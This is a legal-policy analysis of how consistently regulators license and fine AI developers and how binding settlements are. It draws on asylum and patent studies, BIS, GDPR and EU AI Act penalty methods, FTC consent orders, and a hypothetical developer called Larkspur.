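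Emergency relief therefore matters more than the final judgment, but courts are reluctant to grant it against national security officials. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon had ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days. If that period began in early March, it ended before the court ruled on the case.

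A statute could set a deadline for the court as well as the agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might wait 45 days for a final order before it could ask a judge to review the reasons for a halt. At $20 million a week, Larkspur would lose about $129 million in that time. If every halt lapsed after ten days unless a judge had approved it, Larkspur would lose about $29 million before it had a ruling.

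A judge with ten days and no technical training would rely heavily on the government's assessment, and would probably approve most halts at first. The deadline would still force officials to have a written assessment ready when they acted, and the developer's engineers could then try to refute it. If the danger was complicated, the judge could grant a short extension if officials gave the developer access to the test results.

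## Whether licensing decisions and fines are consistent in practice

A halt can end before any judge has reviewed it, so developers depend heavily on officials to treat similar cases alike. Researchers have measured consistency in fields with far more cases, including asylum and patents, and found large differences between officials applying the same law. Some agencies have tried to make their fines more consistent by publishing a method for setting them.

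### Asylum judges and patent examiners

An applicant for asylum in the United States has to show a well-founded fear of persecution, a standard about as open to interpretation as "unreasonable risk". A clerk assigns each case to a judge at random, so over several hundred cases, the judges in one court should see much the same mix of strong and weak claims. If one judge grants asylum far more often than a colleague, the two are probably applying the standard differently.

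*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 percent.

The judge's gender and earlier career were also linked to the outcome. Female judges granted 54 percent of claims, and male judges granted 37 percent. Applicants with a lawyer won 46 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those without one, but this gap is weaker evidence of inconsistency because lawyers may choose stronger cases.

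*Refugee Roulette* recommends better training and more independent appeals, but not quotas for judges. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar who wrote a response to it, warned against drastic remedies and thought people sometimes have to live with inconsistency, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. A superior who can discipline judges for granting too many claims can also influence particular cases. AI licensing has the same problem, since a senior official who can overrule staff to make their decisions consistent could also use that power to help a favored company.

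Patent examiners' work is closer to model licensing, because they read a technical file and decide whether it meets tests in a statute. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, checked what had happened by June 2008 to 9,960 US applications from January 2001. More experienced examiners cited fewer earlier inventions against an application and were more likely to grant the patent, including without a single rejection.

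The study does not establish which examiners were right. Experience may help an examiner recognize a good application quickly, or it may make her less thorough. Either way, a new AI agency would begin with inexperienced staff. If they behaved like patent examiners, the first developers to apply would face more refusals than later ones, even if the agency's published criteria never changed.

### Fines under the EU's privacy law

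Europe provides a better comparison for fines, because dozens of national and regional authorities enforce the same privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier studies, reports fines ranging from €90 to €50 million, and the Irish authority exceeded that range in May 2023 when it fined Meta €1.2 billion. A wide range by itself is weak evidence of inconsistency, because a small shop's mistake and a technology company's deliberate policy should lead to different fines.

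*Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020) tested whether simple statistical models could predict the amount of a fine from the text of the published decision and basic facts about the case, such as the country and the articles of the law that the company had broken. The models predicted the amounts fairly well, and the basic facts were slightly more useful than the text.

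If the country helps to predict the fine, a company may be able to foresee its fine even though another company would pay less elsewhere for the same conduct. But the finding is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than the asylum figures, because nobody assigns companies to countries at random. Ireland supervises many of the largest technology companies and would have reason to impose larger fines than its neighbors even if every authority used the same scale. The authorities also have very different numbers of staff, as *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) points out, which may affect the cases they pursue.

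### Too few frontier developers to measure

The asylum study averaged about 620 decisions per judge. It needed that many because a fair comparison covers only applicants of the same nationality in the same court, which leaves far fewer cases for each judge.

Suppose a licensing agency assigns applications at random to two officials, and one grants 80 percent while the other grants 60 percent. A researcher needs about 80 decisions from each official to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the agency decides 12 applications a year and splits them equally, that takes more than 13 years. A researcher could detect a gap as extreme as Miami's much sooner. If one official refused all six of her applications and the other granted five of his six, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time.

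There may be no second official to compare. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, for example, sent all three letters about Anthropic's models in June. Comparing companies is then more useful, but there are few cases for that too. Suppose the agency refuses four of its 12 applications in a year, including the only two that Larkspur submitted. If the refusals fell at random, both of Larkspur's applications would be among them about 9 percent of the time (4/12 × 3/11). An unbiased agency would therefore produce this pattern roughly once in 11 years, though Larkspur might suspect a grudge.

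Two cases are too few to show statistically whether officials treated Anthropic unfairly compared with OpenAI, so the reasons officials give are better evidence than the results.

An agency could test how consistent its staff are by giving four reviewers the same ten files, some old and some invented, with the companies' names removed, and having each reviewer decide alone. Within a few weeks it would have 40 decisions to compare. The test would show how much the reviewers disagree, but not whether a political appointee later overrules them.

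### The US export penalty matrix

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a method for calculating fines for export violations in its penalty guidelines, Supplement No. 1 to Part 766 of its regulations. If Anthropic had broken the license requirement in June and then settled with BIS, the agency would have used these guidelines as the starting point for the penalty.

An official first works out the value of the transaction, usually from invoices, then decides whether the company reported its own violation and whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. The official uses these findings to set a base penalty, then raises or lowers it for other factors. The legal maximum for each violation is $364,992 (the 2024 figure in the guidelines) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

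If Larkspur exports a controlled model in a single $10 million sale without a license, the legal maximum is $20 million, and the matrix gives these base penalties:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur reported the violation | Up to $5 million (half the transaction value) | Up to $10 million (half the legal maximum) |
| BIS found out another way | Up to $10 million (the transaction value) | Up to $20 million (the legal maximum) |

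Larkspur can tell from the matrix that reporting itself would halve the maximum fine, but not how much it would actually pay, because every cell gives a maximum and no minimum.

The director of BIS's enforcement office decides whether a case is egregious. Under the guidelines, the director gives most weight to whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much the violation harmed the aims of export control. The director also gives substantial weight to "Factor D", which is described there as the company's individual characteristics. In the current list, however, Factor D is a deliberate failure to disclose a violation, and individual characteristics are Factor E. BIS apparently forgot to update the reference when it added the new factor in 2024. A company that hid a violation therefore cannot be sure how much hiding it will count when the director decides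 whether the case is egregious.

How BIS counts violations could matter even more for an AI service. Suppose Larkspur sells $200 subscriptions to 1,000 foreign customers after BIS has told it to get a license. If BIS treats the sales as one transaction worth $200,000, the legal maximum is $400,000. If it treats each subscription as a separate transaction, the maximum is $364,992 each, or about $365 million in total. The count makes no difference in a non-egregious case, because the transaction values add up to $200,000 either way. BIS says it will generally charge only the most serious violation per transaction if a company settles early, but it does not define in its guidelines what counts as a transaction for an online service.

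BIS has also changed its position on how much discretion its officials should have. It revised the guidelines in 2016 to make penalties "more predictable and transparent", then revised them again in 2024 and announced that the new version gave its enforcement office "increased discretion".

BIS explained the second revision in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). Under the old guidelines, the base penalty for a $100 million transaction was at most $125,000 if the case was not egregious and the company had reported it. BIS thought this was too little to deter anyone. The ceiling for the same case is now $50 million, 400 times as high. BIS also removed the fixed percentages for mitigating factors, such as a reduction of up to 25 percent for a first violation. It said companies had wrongly treated these as discounts they were entitled to, and that no set of percentages could cover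 every combination of facts.

The complaint about deterrence is fair, since $125,000 is only 0.125 percent of $100 million. But BIS could have fixed the problem by raising the cap to, say, 10 percent of the transaction value, and companies would still have had a figure to plan around. An official could also follow a published range in most cases and explain why an unusual case fell outside it, which weakens the argument about percentages.

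The guidelines do not bind BIS either. A company has no right to a settlement offer or to particular terms, whatever BIS accepted from others. In its separate guidance on foreign boycotts, BIS states a policy of treating similar cases similarly, but it still denies companies any right to equal terms. Courts would give little help to a company that pays more than a competitor, because they accept unequal penalties if each is lawful, as *Butz* showed.

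### The European and Chinese methods

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, adopted the final version of its method for GDPR fines in May 2023. Under its Guidelines 04/2022, an authority takes five steps:

1. Decide which conduct to punish and whether it amounts to one infringement or several.
2. Set a starting amount from the type of infringement, its seriousness and the company's turnover.
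3. Raise or lower the amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.
4. Check that the result is within the legal maximum.
5. Check that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if necessary.

The second step narrows the choice more than the BIS matrix does. The GDPR's higher maximum is 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of €50 billion therefore faces at most €2 billion, and the Board's bands give these starting amounts:

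| Seriousness | Share of the maximum | Starting amount |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 10 percent | Up to €200 million |
| Medium | 10 to 20 percent | €200 million to €400 million |
| High | 20 to 100 percent | €400 million to €2 billion |

Unlike BIS, the Board sets a minimum starting amount for medium and serious cases. A company can also dispute one identifiable choice, the level of seriousness, instead of the whole fine.

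The fine still depends on the official's judgment at several points. Two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether a leak of chat histories is of medium or high seriousness, and the high band alone spans €1.6 billion. The third step has no percentages, and the fifth lets an authority revise the result of the other four. The Board warns that setting a fine is not just arithmetic. The method is therefore most useful if each authority publishes its figures at every step, so that the next company can see where its own case differs.

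The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued provisions on penalty discretion that took effect in August 2025. Its offices sort violations into grades that carry no penalty or a reduced, lighter, ordinary or heavier one. In Chinese law, a "lighter" fine stays within the statutory range, while a "reduced" fine goes below the minimum. If the range is 100,000 to 1 million yuan, for example, a lighter fine might be 200,000 yuan and a reduced one 50,000.

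Grades are particularly useful where many local offices apply the same law, because they give a company in one province some idea of what an office in another would do. Officials still have to choose the grade, however. Chinese law also lets them waive the penalty for a first violation if it did only minor harm and the company corrected it promptly, but a developer could easily disagree with an official about whether the harm was minor.

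### What AI laws provide

The EU's AI Act sets a very high maximum fine but gives little guidance on how large a fine should be within that limit. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently break their duties, for example by refusing to give the Commission information or access to a model. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power in August 2026.

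The Commission must set a proportionate fine, taking into account the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine itself, whereas a US court would normally send the decision back to the agency.

The Commission does not appear to have published a method for calculating these fines. The method it has used for antitrust fines since 2006 starts by multiplying a share of the company's sales in the affected market by the number of years the violation lasted. That would be awkward to apply to AI models, because a developer may give a model away and a dangerous release might last only a week.

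The American state laws set much lower maximum fines. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's RAISE Act has the same limit for a first violation and a $3 million limit for later ones. The audits Illinois will require should at least give its officials better evidence of how serious a violation was.

A provider with an annual turnover of €50 billion that broke a reporting duty imposed by both the EU and New York would face a fine of up to €1.5 billion in the EU. In New York, the maximum for a first violation would be about $1 million, or roughly ten minutes of the provider's turnover.

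New York's penalty is easier to plan for because even an inconsistent official could not fine a developer much. The low cap is also a weakness, since a developer could treat a known $1 million fine as the price of ignoring the law. The total could rise if the attorney general counted violations separately, but the maximum for ten violations would be $28 million, still less than 2 percent of the EU maximum.

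In the EU, the provider's exposure to fines depends almost entirely on how the Commission uses its discretion. If the Commission borrowed the privacy board's bands, the fine for a minor infringement would start at no more than €150 million, and the fine for a medium one at between €150 million and €300 million. If the Commission published even these rough bands, developers would know much more about their likely fines than they can learn from Article 101.

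### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The first court to review Europe's best-known fine on a frontier developer overturned it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened its investigation after press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the fault, it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. It suspended the ban in April on condition that OpenAI took several measures, including an information campaign.

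In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not reported the data breach to the regulator, had begun training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had an inadequate privacy policy, did not check users' ages and had not run the required campaign. The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period.

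On 18 March 2026 a judge in Rome annulled the whole decision because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it (Tribunale di Roma (2026)). Under the GDPR, a company with a main or single base in the EU normally deals with one lead authority, in the country where that base is. The Irish authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had formally begun the penalty proceedings. The judge held that the Garante was entitled to begin the proceedings but should then have handed the case to the Irish authority.

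The Garante had sent Ireland only the ongoing violations and kept those it considered complete before February 2024. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. She added that the Garante's approach would create uncertainty, because officials would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before anyone knew which authority was competent. Other national authorities investigating OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

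The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether €15 million was a fair amount, so developers learned nothing about either from the ruling. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

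The Garante also fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025 on partly similar grounds. Luka is far smaller than OpenAI, so its fine was probably much larger relative to its revenue. Two cases are too few to tell whether this was unequal treatment or a response to the particular risks of a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner to vulnerable users.

The AI Act should avoid this kind of dispute for general-purpose models because only the Commission enforces the duties for them, so a developer will know who can fine it. But there will be no second authority whose fines could show that the Commission's are unusually harsh.

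### Whether a US agency can collect a fine without a jury

In the United States, a published penalty method may give only a first estimate of the fine if the developer can insist on a jury trial. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury trial in certain civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The Court reasoned that civil penalties are meant to punish, which is traditionally a matter for courts of law, and that the claim closely resembled a common-law action for fraud.

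The decision threatened many other agencies' powers. Justice Sotomayor warned in her dissent that it could call more than 200 statutes into question. The Court limited the decision's effect on 4 June 2026 in a case about fines from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The FCC had fined four mobile phone companies between about $12 million (Sprint) and about $80 million (T-Mobile) for failing to protect customers' location data.

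The Court upheld the FCC's procedure by 8 votes to 1 because the agency's fines do not bind the company. A company that is fined can pay and then appeal to a court without a jury. If it does nothing instead, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury would hear the case afresh with no deference to the FCC's findings. The company owes no interest in the meantime. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties directly, for instance by taking them out of someone's wages.

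Congress could use the FCC's procedure as a model for fines on AI developers. An agency would investigate a developer and announce a penalty, but the developer would not have to pay unless it lost a trial. A jury with no experience of AI cases might be harder to predict than the agency. The Justice Department would also have discretion over whether to sue, and might decline to sue one developer but pursue a rival for the same violation.

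Larkspur would also worry about its next license. The phone companies argued that no company wants to defy its main regulator, even if it has a legal right to. The Court answered in part that the Communications Act forbids the FCC from using an unpaid fine against a company in other proceedings until a court has ordered payment. An AI licensing law that copied the procedure would need the same protection. Otherwise an official could delay Larkspur's license until the company paid the $50 million, and Larkspur would never get its trial.

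*Jarkesy*'s effect on BIS, which can impose export penalties itself, is less certain. The Court recognizes an exception to the jury right for certain historic categories of government business, including foreign commerce, and ordinary export penalties probably fall within it. A developer would have a better argument for a jury trial if its only violation was letting a foreign employee use a model at an office in California. The transaction would not have crossed a border, but the government could reply that Congress has long treated such access as an export.

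Both decisions concern money, and suspending a license is not a civil penalty, so an agency could probably still do it without a jury. If Congress made fines slower to collect but left suspensions as easy as before, officials might suspend a license for a violation that would once have led to a modest fine. At $20 million a week, a three-week suspension would cost Larkspur $60 million, more than the $50 million fine it could have contested before a jury.

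## Whether settlements bind the developer and the agency

A developer that could lose more from a suspension than from a fine has good reason to settle. It may give up a product or pay for years of audits because an official has agreed to close the case. How binding that agreement is depends mostly on its legal form and how precisely the two sides wrote it.

### Four forms of promise

Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer of a hacking model, promises that outside experts will test each new model before release. It could make this promise in four ways, which differ greatly in legal force.

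The weakest commitment is a public pledge on Larkspur's website. Nobody could sue simply to make Larkspur keep it, and Larkspur could delete it at any time. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that deceives its customers. It has used this power against companies that falsely claimed to take part in a voluntary program for protecting Europeans' data. If Larkspur advertised outside testing but did none, the FTC could bring a similar case.

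Larkspur could instead give an agency a written undertaking. Some statutes make undertakings enforceable. British merger law, for example, lets the competition authority go to court if a company breaks one. Without such a statute, the agency can usually respond to a breach only by using a power it had agreed not to use, such as fining Larkspur for the original violation.

A consent order from an agency is stronger. A company that breaches an FTC order faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation (the 2025 figure), and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. If Larkspur ignored a testing duty for a year, the maximum penalty would be about $19 million. The government has to sue to collect it.

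The strongest form of settlement is a consent order that a judge signs, often called a consent decree. A company that disobeys it is in contempt of court. Only the court can change the decree, and if one party objects to a change, the other normally has to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
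| Public pledge | Nobody directly; the FTC or a state attorney general if it deceived customers | The developer | Bad publicity, possibly a deception case |
| Undertaking | The agency, but in court only if a statute or contract allows it | Both sides by agreement, or the agency alone if it reserved the right | Return of the penalty or restriction that the agency had dropped |
| Agency consent order | The agency or the Justice Department, through a lawsuit | The agency, after hearing from the developer | Civil penalties for each violation |
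| Court decree | The agency, by asking the judge | The judge | Contempt sanctions |

A developer may still fear an undertaking more than a consent order if the agency's fallback power is severe enough.

### Facebook's breach of its 2012 order

Facebook's 2012 consent order with the FTC included no fine. It banned the company from misrepresenting how it protected and shared personal information, and required it to maintain a reasonable privacy program. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties once the company is under an order. By settling, Facebook avoided a lawsuit but took on a much larger risk of future penalties.

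According to the FTC (2019), Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. The notice had told users that apps used by their friends could receive their information, and Facebook kept sharing that information after the notice was gone. In April 2014 the company announced that it would stop, but it gave developers with existing apps another year. The FTC alleged that some of the sharing continued until at least June 2018.

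Facebook settled again in 2019, accepting a new 20-year order and a $5 billion penalty, equal to about 33 days of its 2018 revenue. The 2012 order did bind the company in that breaking it was eventually very expensive, but by then the alleged violations had gone on for more than five years.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the new settlement. One of them, Chopra, wrote in his *Dissenting Statement* (2019) that the violations were a direct result of Facebook's advertising business, which earns more when the company collects more data. He thought the settlement did too little to change that incentive. The same problem could arise with a frontier developer that promises to delay risky releases while its revenue depends on launching before its rivals.

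The majority did make the new order much more specific. Facebook must encrypt passwords and report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, must certify every quarter that the company is complying with its privacy program, and he faces civil and criminal penalties if a certification is false.

### Orders too vague to enforce

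LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, contested its FTC order instead of settling. A file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer had exposed a document containing personal information on 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a data-security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat explained why the FTC's order was unenforceable by imagining a hearing at which the FTC tried to enforce it. The FTC says that LabMD's program lacks a certain measure, and its expert testifies that any reasonable program needs one. LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The judge cannot determine from the order which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge ordered LabMD to add the measure anyway, he would be rewriting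 the order, and the FTC could return the next month to ask for another.

The court assumed that LabMD's poor security had been unlawful. It voided the order only because a company facing severe penalties must be able to tell what the order requires.

Facebook's 2012 duty to keep a "reasonable" privacy program had a similar weakness. The FTC majority (2019) said Facebook had broken it by letting money influence its enforcement of rules against app developers. Facebook settled, so no judge decided whether the duty was clear enough. The order's ban on misrepresentation gave the FTC a much better case, because a judge can compare what a company told users with what it did. The $5 billion penalty is therefore good evidence that a clear prohibition has force, but weak evidence that a duty to be "reasonable" does.

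*LabMD* binds only the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. A company that settles with the FTC also gives up its right to challenge the order's validity, though it could still argue in a later penalty case that the order was too vague to obey. If Larkspur agreed to "reasonable testing", it wouldn't know how much testing to do, and the agency couldn't be sure of collecting a penalty.

### Whether the agency can change its mind

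Rytr, a small company, sells an AI writing assistant that could once generate customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this feature gave Rytr's customers a means of deceiving the public and that offering it was unfair. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews. The public had until 4 November to comment, according to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). On 16 December the FTC approved the order over the dissents of Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

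A year later Ferguson was the FTC's chairman. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC canceled the Rytr order by two votes to none, the first result of that review, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson and another Republican, Mark Meador, were by then the only commissioners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

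In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners, Ferguson and Meador, concluded that the original complaint had described no violation. The complaint didn't allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself or knew customers were using its reviews to mislead people, and it didn't identify a false review that anyone had published. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. Since the original order corrected no violation, he and Meador saw no consumer benefit that could justify its burden on innovation.

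The FTC commissioners may well be right about the complaint, but they did not claim that any fact about Rytr had changed since 2024. The FTC Act lets the agency reopen an order when the facts or the law have changed, or when "the public interest so requires". The commissioners relied on the public interest, and on old court rulings that give the FTC broad discretion to decide what the public interest is.

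Before lifting the ban in its order, the FTC would normally have had to send Rytr its reasons and allow 30 days for a response. Rytr waived both requirements, since it was being freed from the ban. Any rival that had removed its own review feature after reading the order had no say in the decision.

The FTC claims the same power to make an order stricter. In 2023 it proposed to change the 2020 order that put its 2019 settlement with Facebook, now Meta, into effect. The changes would have barred Meta from using minors' data to target advertisements and from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy program had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. Meta objected that it had never agreed to this. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* rejected the objection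 and held that the agency may reopen a consent order as it may any other.

Meta has an advantage that Rytr lacked because a federal court had also approved Meta's settlement. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that the trial court kept jurisdiction over the settlement because the court's own order included the details of the FTC's order as an attachment (Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025)). Meta could therefore keep asking a judge to block the change. In April 2026 the government was still opposing this, arguing that Meta had settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026)).

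A developer that settles can expect the old case to stay closed, but it can be much less sure that its duties will stay the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (2019) explains that, in return for the $5 billion, the FTC agreed to resolve any allegation that Facebook or its officers had broken the 2012 order or the FTC Act. The dispute since 2023 has been about Meta's future duties, and nobody has tried to collect a second penalty for the same conduct.

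### How closely judges look at a settlement

A developer that wants more stability can ask for a court decree. The judge who signs it will probably not examine the settlement very closely.

In 2011 the SEC accused Citigroup of negligently misleading investors about a billion-dollar fund. Citigroup had helped choose the fund's assets and then bet against them. It made about $160 million, while investors lost more than $700 million. Citigroup agreed to hand over its profit with $30 million in interest and pay a $95 million penalty, without admitting anything. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the settlement because neither side had given him any established facts to judge it by.

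The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overruled Judge Rakoff in 2014. It held that a judge should mainly check that a settlement is lawful and clear, resolves the claims, and does not result from improper collusion. If the settlement includes an injunction, the judge must also ask whether it would harm the public interest, but should give significant deference to the agency's view. The judge may not ask whether the penalty is adequate or require the agency to prove its allegations. Rakoff then gave way and approved the settlement in *SEC v. Citi Opinion Approving Settlement* (2014).

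A Harvard Law Review comment, *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc.*, agreed that Judge Rakoff had gone too far but predicted that judges would now rubber-stamp settlements. It argued that they should compare the penalty with the company's gains and its victims' losses. Citigroup's total payment was about 40 percent of investors' losses. A judge might accept that figure if the SEC had a weak case, but the Second Circuit's test would give her no reason to ask whether it did.

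A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a court will approve the settlement it negotiated, but its competitors have much less reason to trust that the settlement was fair. If judges took the clarity requirement seriously, though, they could catch vague terms like those in the LabMD order before anyone had to obey them.

A decree is also hard to end. In February 2026 the Second Circuit upheld a judge's refusal to approve a new agreement between the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and a New York ironworkers' union. The agreement would have loosened and then ended the court's supervision of the union's hiring practices, in a discrimination case that began 55 years earlier (Maatman, Slotnick and Underwood, 2026, *Settlement Stalled Yet Again*). The union is still under supervision even though the Commission was willing to release it, whereas Rytr's order ended as soon as the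 company and the agency that issued it both wanted it to. A developer that asks for a decree should probably also ask for an expiry date.

### Whether other developers can rely on a settlement

Most companies learn what an agency expects from settlements they had no part in. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the FTC's privacy settlements work much like common law, the law that judges build from case to case. Nearly every FTC privacy case had ended in a settlement. Privacy lawyers studied the settlements closely and advised their clients to follow them, and the FTC mostly kept to its earlier approach.

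Critics object that no court tested these settlements. Judges develop common law in contested cases, where each side attacks the other's theory and the loser can appeal. A company may accept a settlement based on a weak legal theory because a lawsuit would cost more than obeying the order. Justin Hurwitz made a version of this objection in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016).

Federal law lets the FTC seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already found unlawful in a case against someone else, unless that finding was in a consent order. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel group's data security, the Third Circuit thought the FTC's consent orders were of little use to a company trying to work out what the law required, but found the complaints published with them more helpful.

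Solove and Hartzog were probably right about how lawyers behave. Larkspur's lawyers would certainly read a settlement between the agency and Larkspur's rival Fenwick. They could learn from it what the agency's current leaders dislike, but after Rytr they should not assume the next leaders will agree.

A developer that settles with an agency may not get the same deal as others who settle the same case. The UK Supreme Court ruled against two companies that sought equal treatment in *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018).

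The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which the Competition and Markets Authority later replaced, had accused tobacco manufacturers and retailers of unlawful agreements on cigarette prices. Several of them settled in 2008 in return for lower fines. One retailer, TM Retail, asked what would happen if other companies fought the case and won. An official assured TM Retail that it would benefit from their victory. The other companies that settled received no such assurance.

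Six companies did appeal and won in 2011. The OFT then paid TM Retail the amount of its fine, about £2.7 million. Gallaher, which had paid about £50 million, and Somerfield, which had paid about £4 million, asked for the same treatment. The OFT refused, explaining that it had given TM Retail the assurance by mistake.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the authority. Lord Carnwath held that English public law contains no separate duty to treat people equally. Unequal treatment matters only if it is irrational or breaks a promise that someone was entitled to rely on. The OFT had a rational reason to pay the one company that had received an assurance, and its mistake did not oblige it to spend more public money on the others. Gallaher could have appealed in 2010 but chose not to.

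The result seems harsh, since Gallaher lost £50 million largely because it did not ask a question that TM Retail asked. A developer that settles alongside others should therefore ask for a written term giving it any better deal that the agency offers them. In the United States, too, a court that tolerates unequal penalties is unlikely to help a company that did not ask for such a term.

### Binding commitments under the EU's AI Act

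The EU has a procedure designed to bind both sides. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or have the model restricted or withdrawn. Before the Commission does either, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model is in the Act's strictest category and the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

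Suppose the AI Office worries that Larkspur's model helps amateurs attack hospitals. Larkspur offers to block such requests and to have an outside firm check the filter every month. If the Commission accepts, Larkspur must honor its offer, and the Commission formally closes the matter.

Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, but it does not separately mention a commitment the provider volunteered. The Commission could argue that "requested" also covers volunteered commitments, or it could formally request the same measure after a breach and fine the provider for ignoring the request. Article 93 also lists no grounds for reopening the matter, so Larkspur cannot tell how long the closure will last.

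EU antitrust law has a similar procedure without these gaps. The Commission may fine a company for breaking a binding commitment, and it may reopen a case only if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitment, or the company gave misleading information. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to offer millions of Windows users the choice of web browsers that it had promised in 2009. The Commission could copy these three grounds for reopening a case into each decision under the AI Act, which would give developers much better protection than a US agency's consent order does. It does not appear to have accepted any commitments under the Act yet.

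### The legal force of Anthropic's June undertakings

Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Anthropic's models in return for promises that have no statutory basis. Neither the department nor a court put them in an order, and neither side has published a contract. If Anthropic failed to report malicious activity, the department would probably have no grounds to sue.

The agency could send another letter imposing a license requirement, but it claimed that power before Anthropic promised anything. The undertakings would give officials a reason to use the power and might make its use easier to defend politically, but they would not expand it.

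A second halt could still cost Anthropic far more than breaching an ordinary consent order. At $20 million a week, the figure used for Larkspur, an 18-day halt costs about $51 million. The FTC would have to prove more than 960 violations, each penalized at the maximum rate, to impose that much in penalties. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to keep its promises even if no court could enforce them.

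The bargain binds the government even less than it binds Anthropic. Lutnick never promised not to restrict the models again if Anthropic complied, and even if he had, US courts very rarely hold the federal government to an official's informal assurance. If the department restricted the models again after Anthropic had kept all its promises, the company could bring only the few claims that the export exemption doesn't bar.

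Anthropic also published a longer list of commitments, and the FTC could in theory treat a false statement in it as deceptive. Deception would be easier to show for a promise that customers care about, such as investigating jailbreaks, than for the promise of computing power for government research.

The Commerce Department has a much stronger form of settlement for companies that break export rules. In 2017, ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, settled with the department over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. The settlement included a suspended order cutting ZTE off from American technology. In April 2018 the department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and activated the order. ZTE soon had to stop its main operations. That June it agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and accept a compliance team chosen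 by the department.

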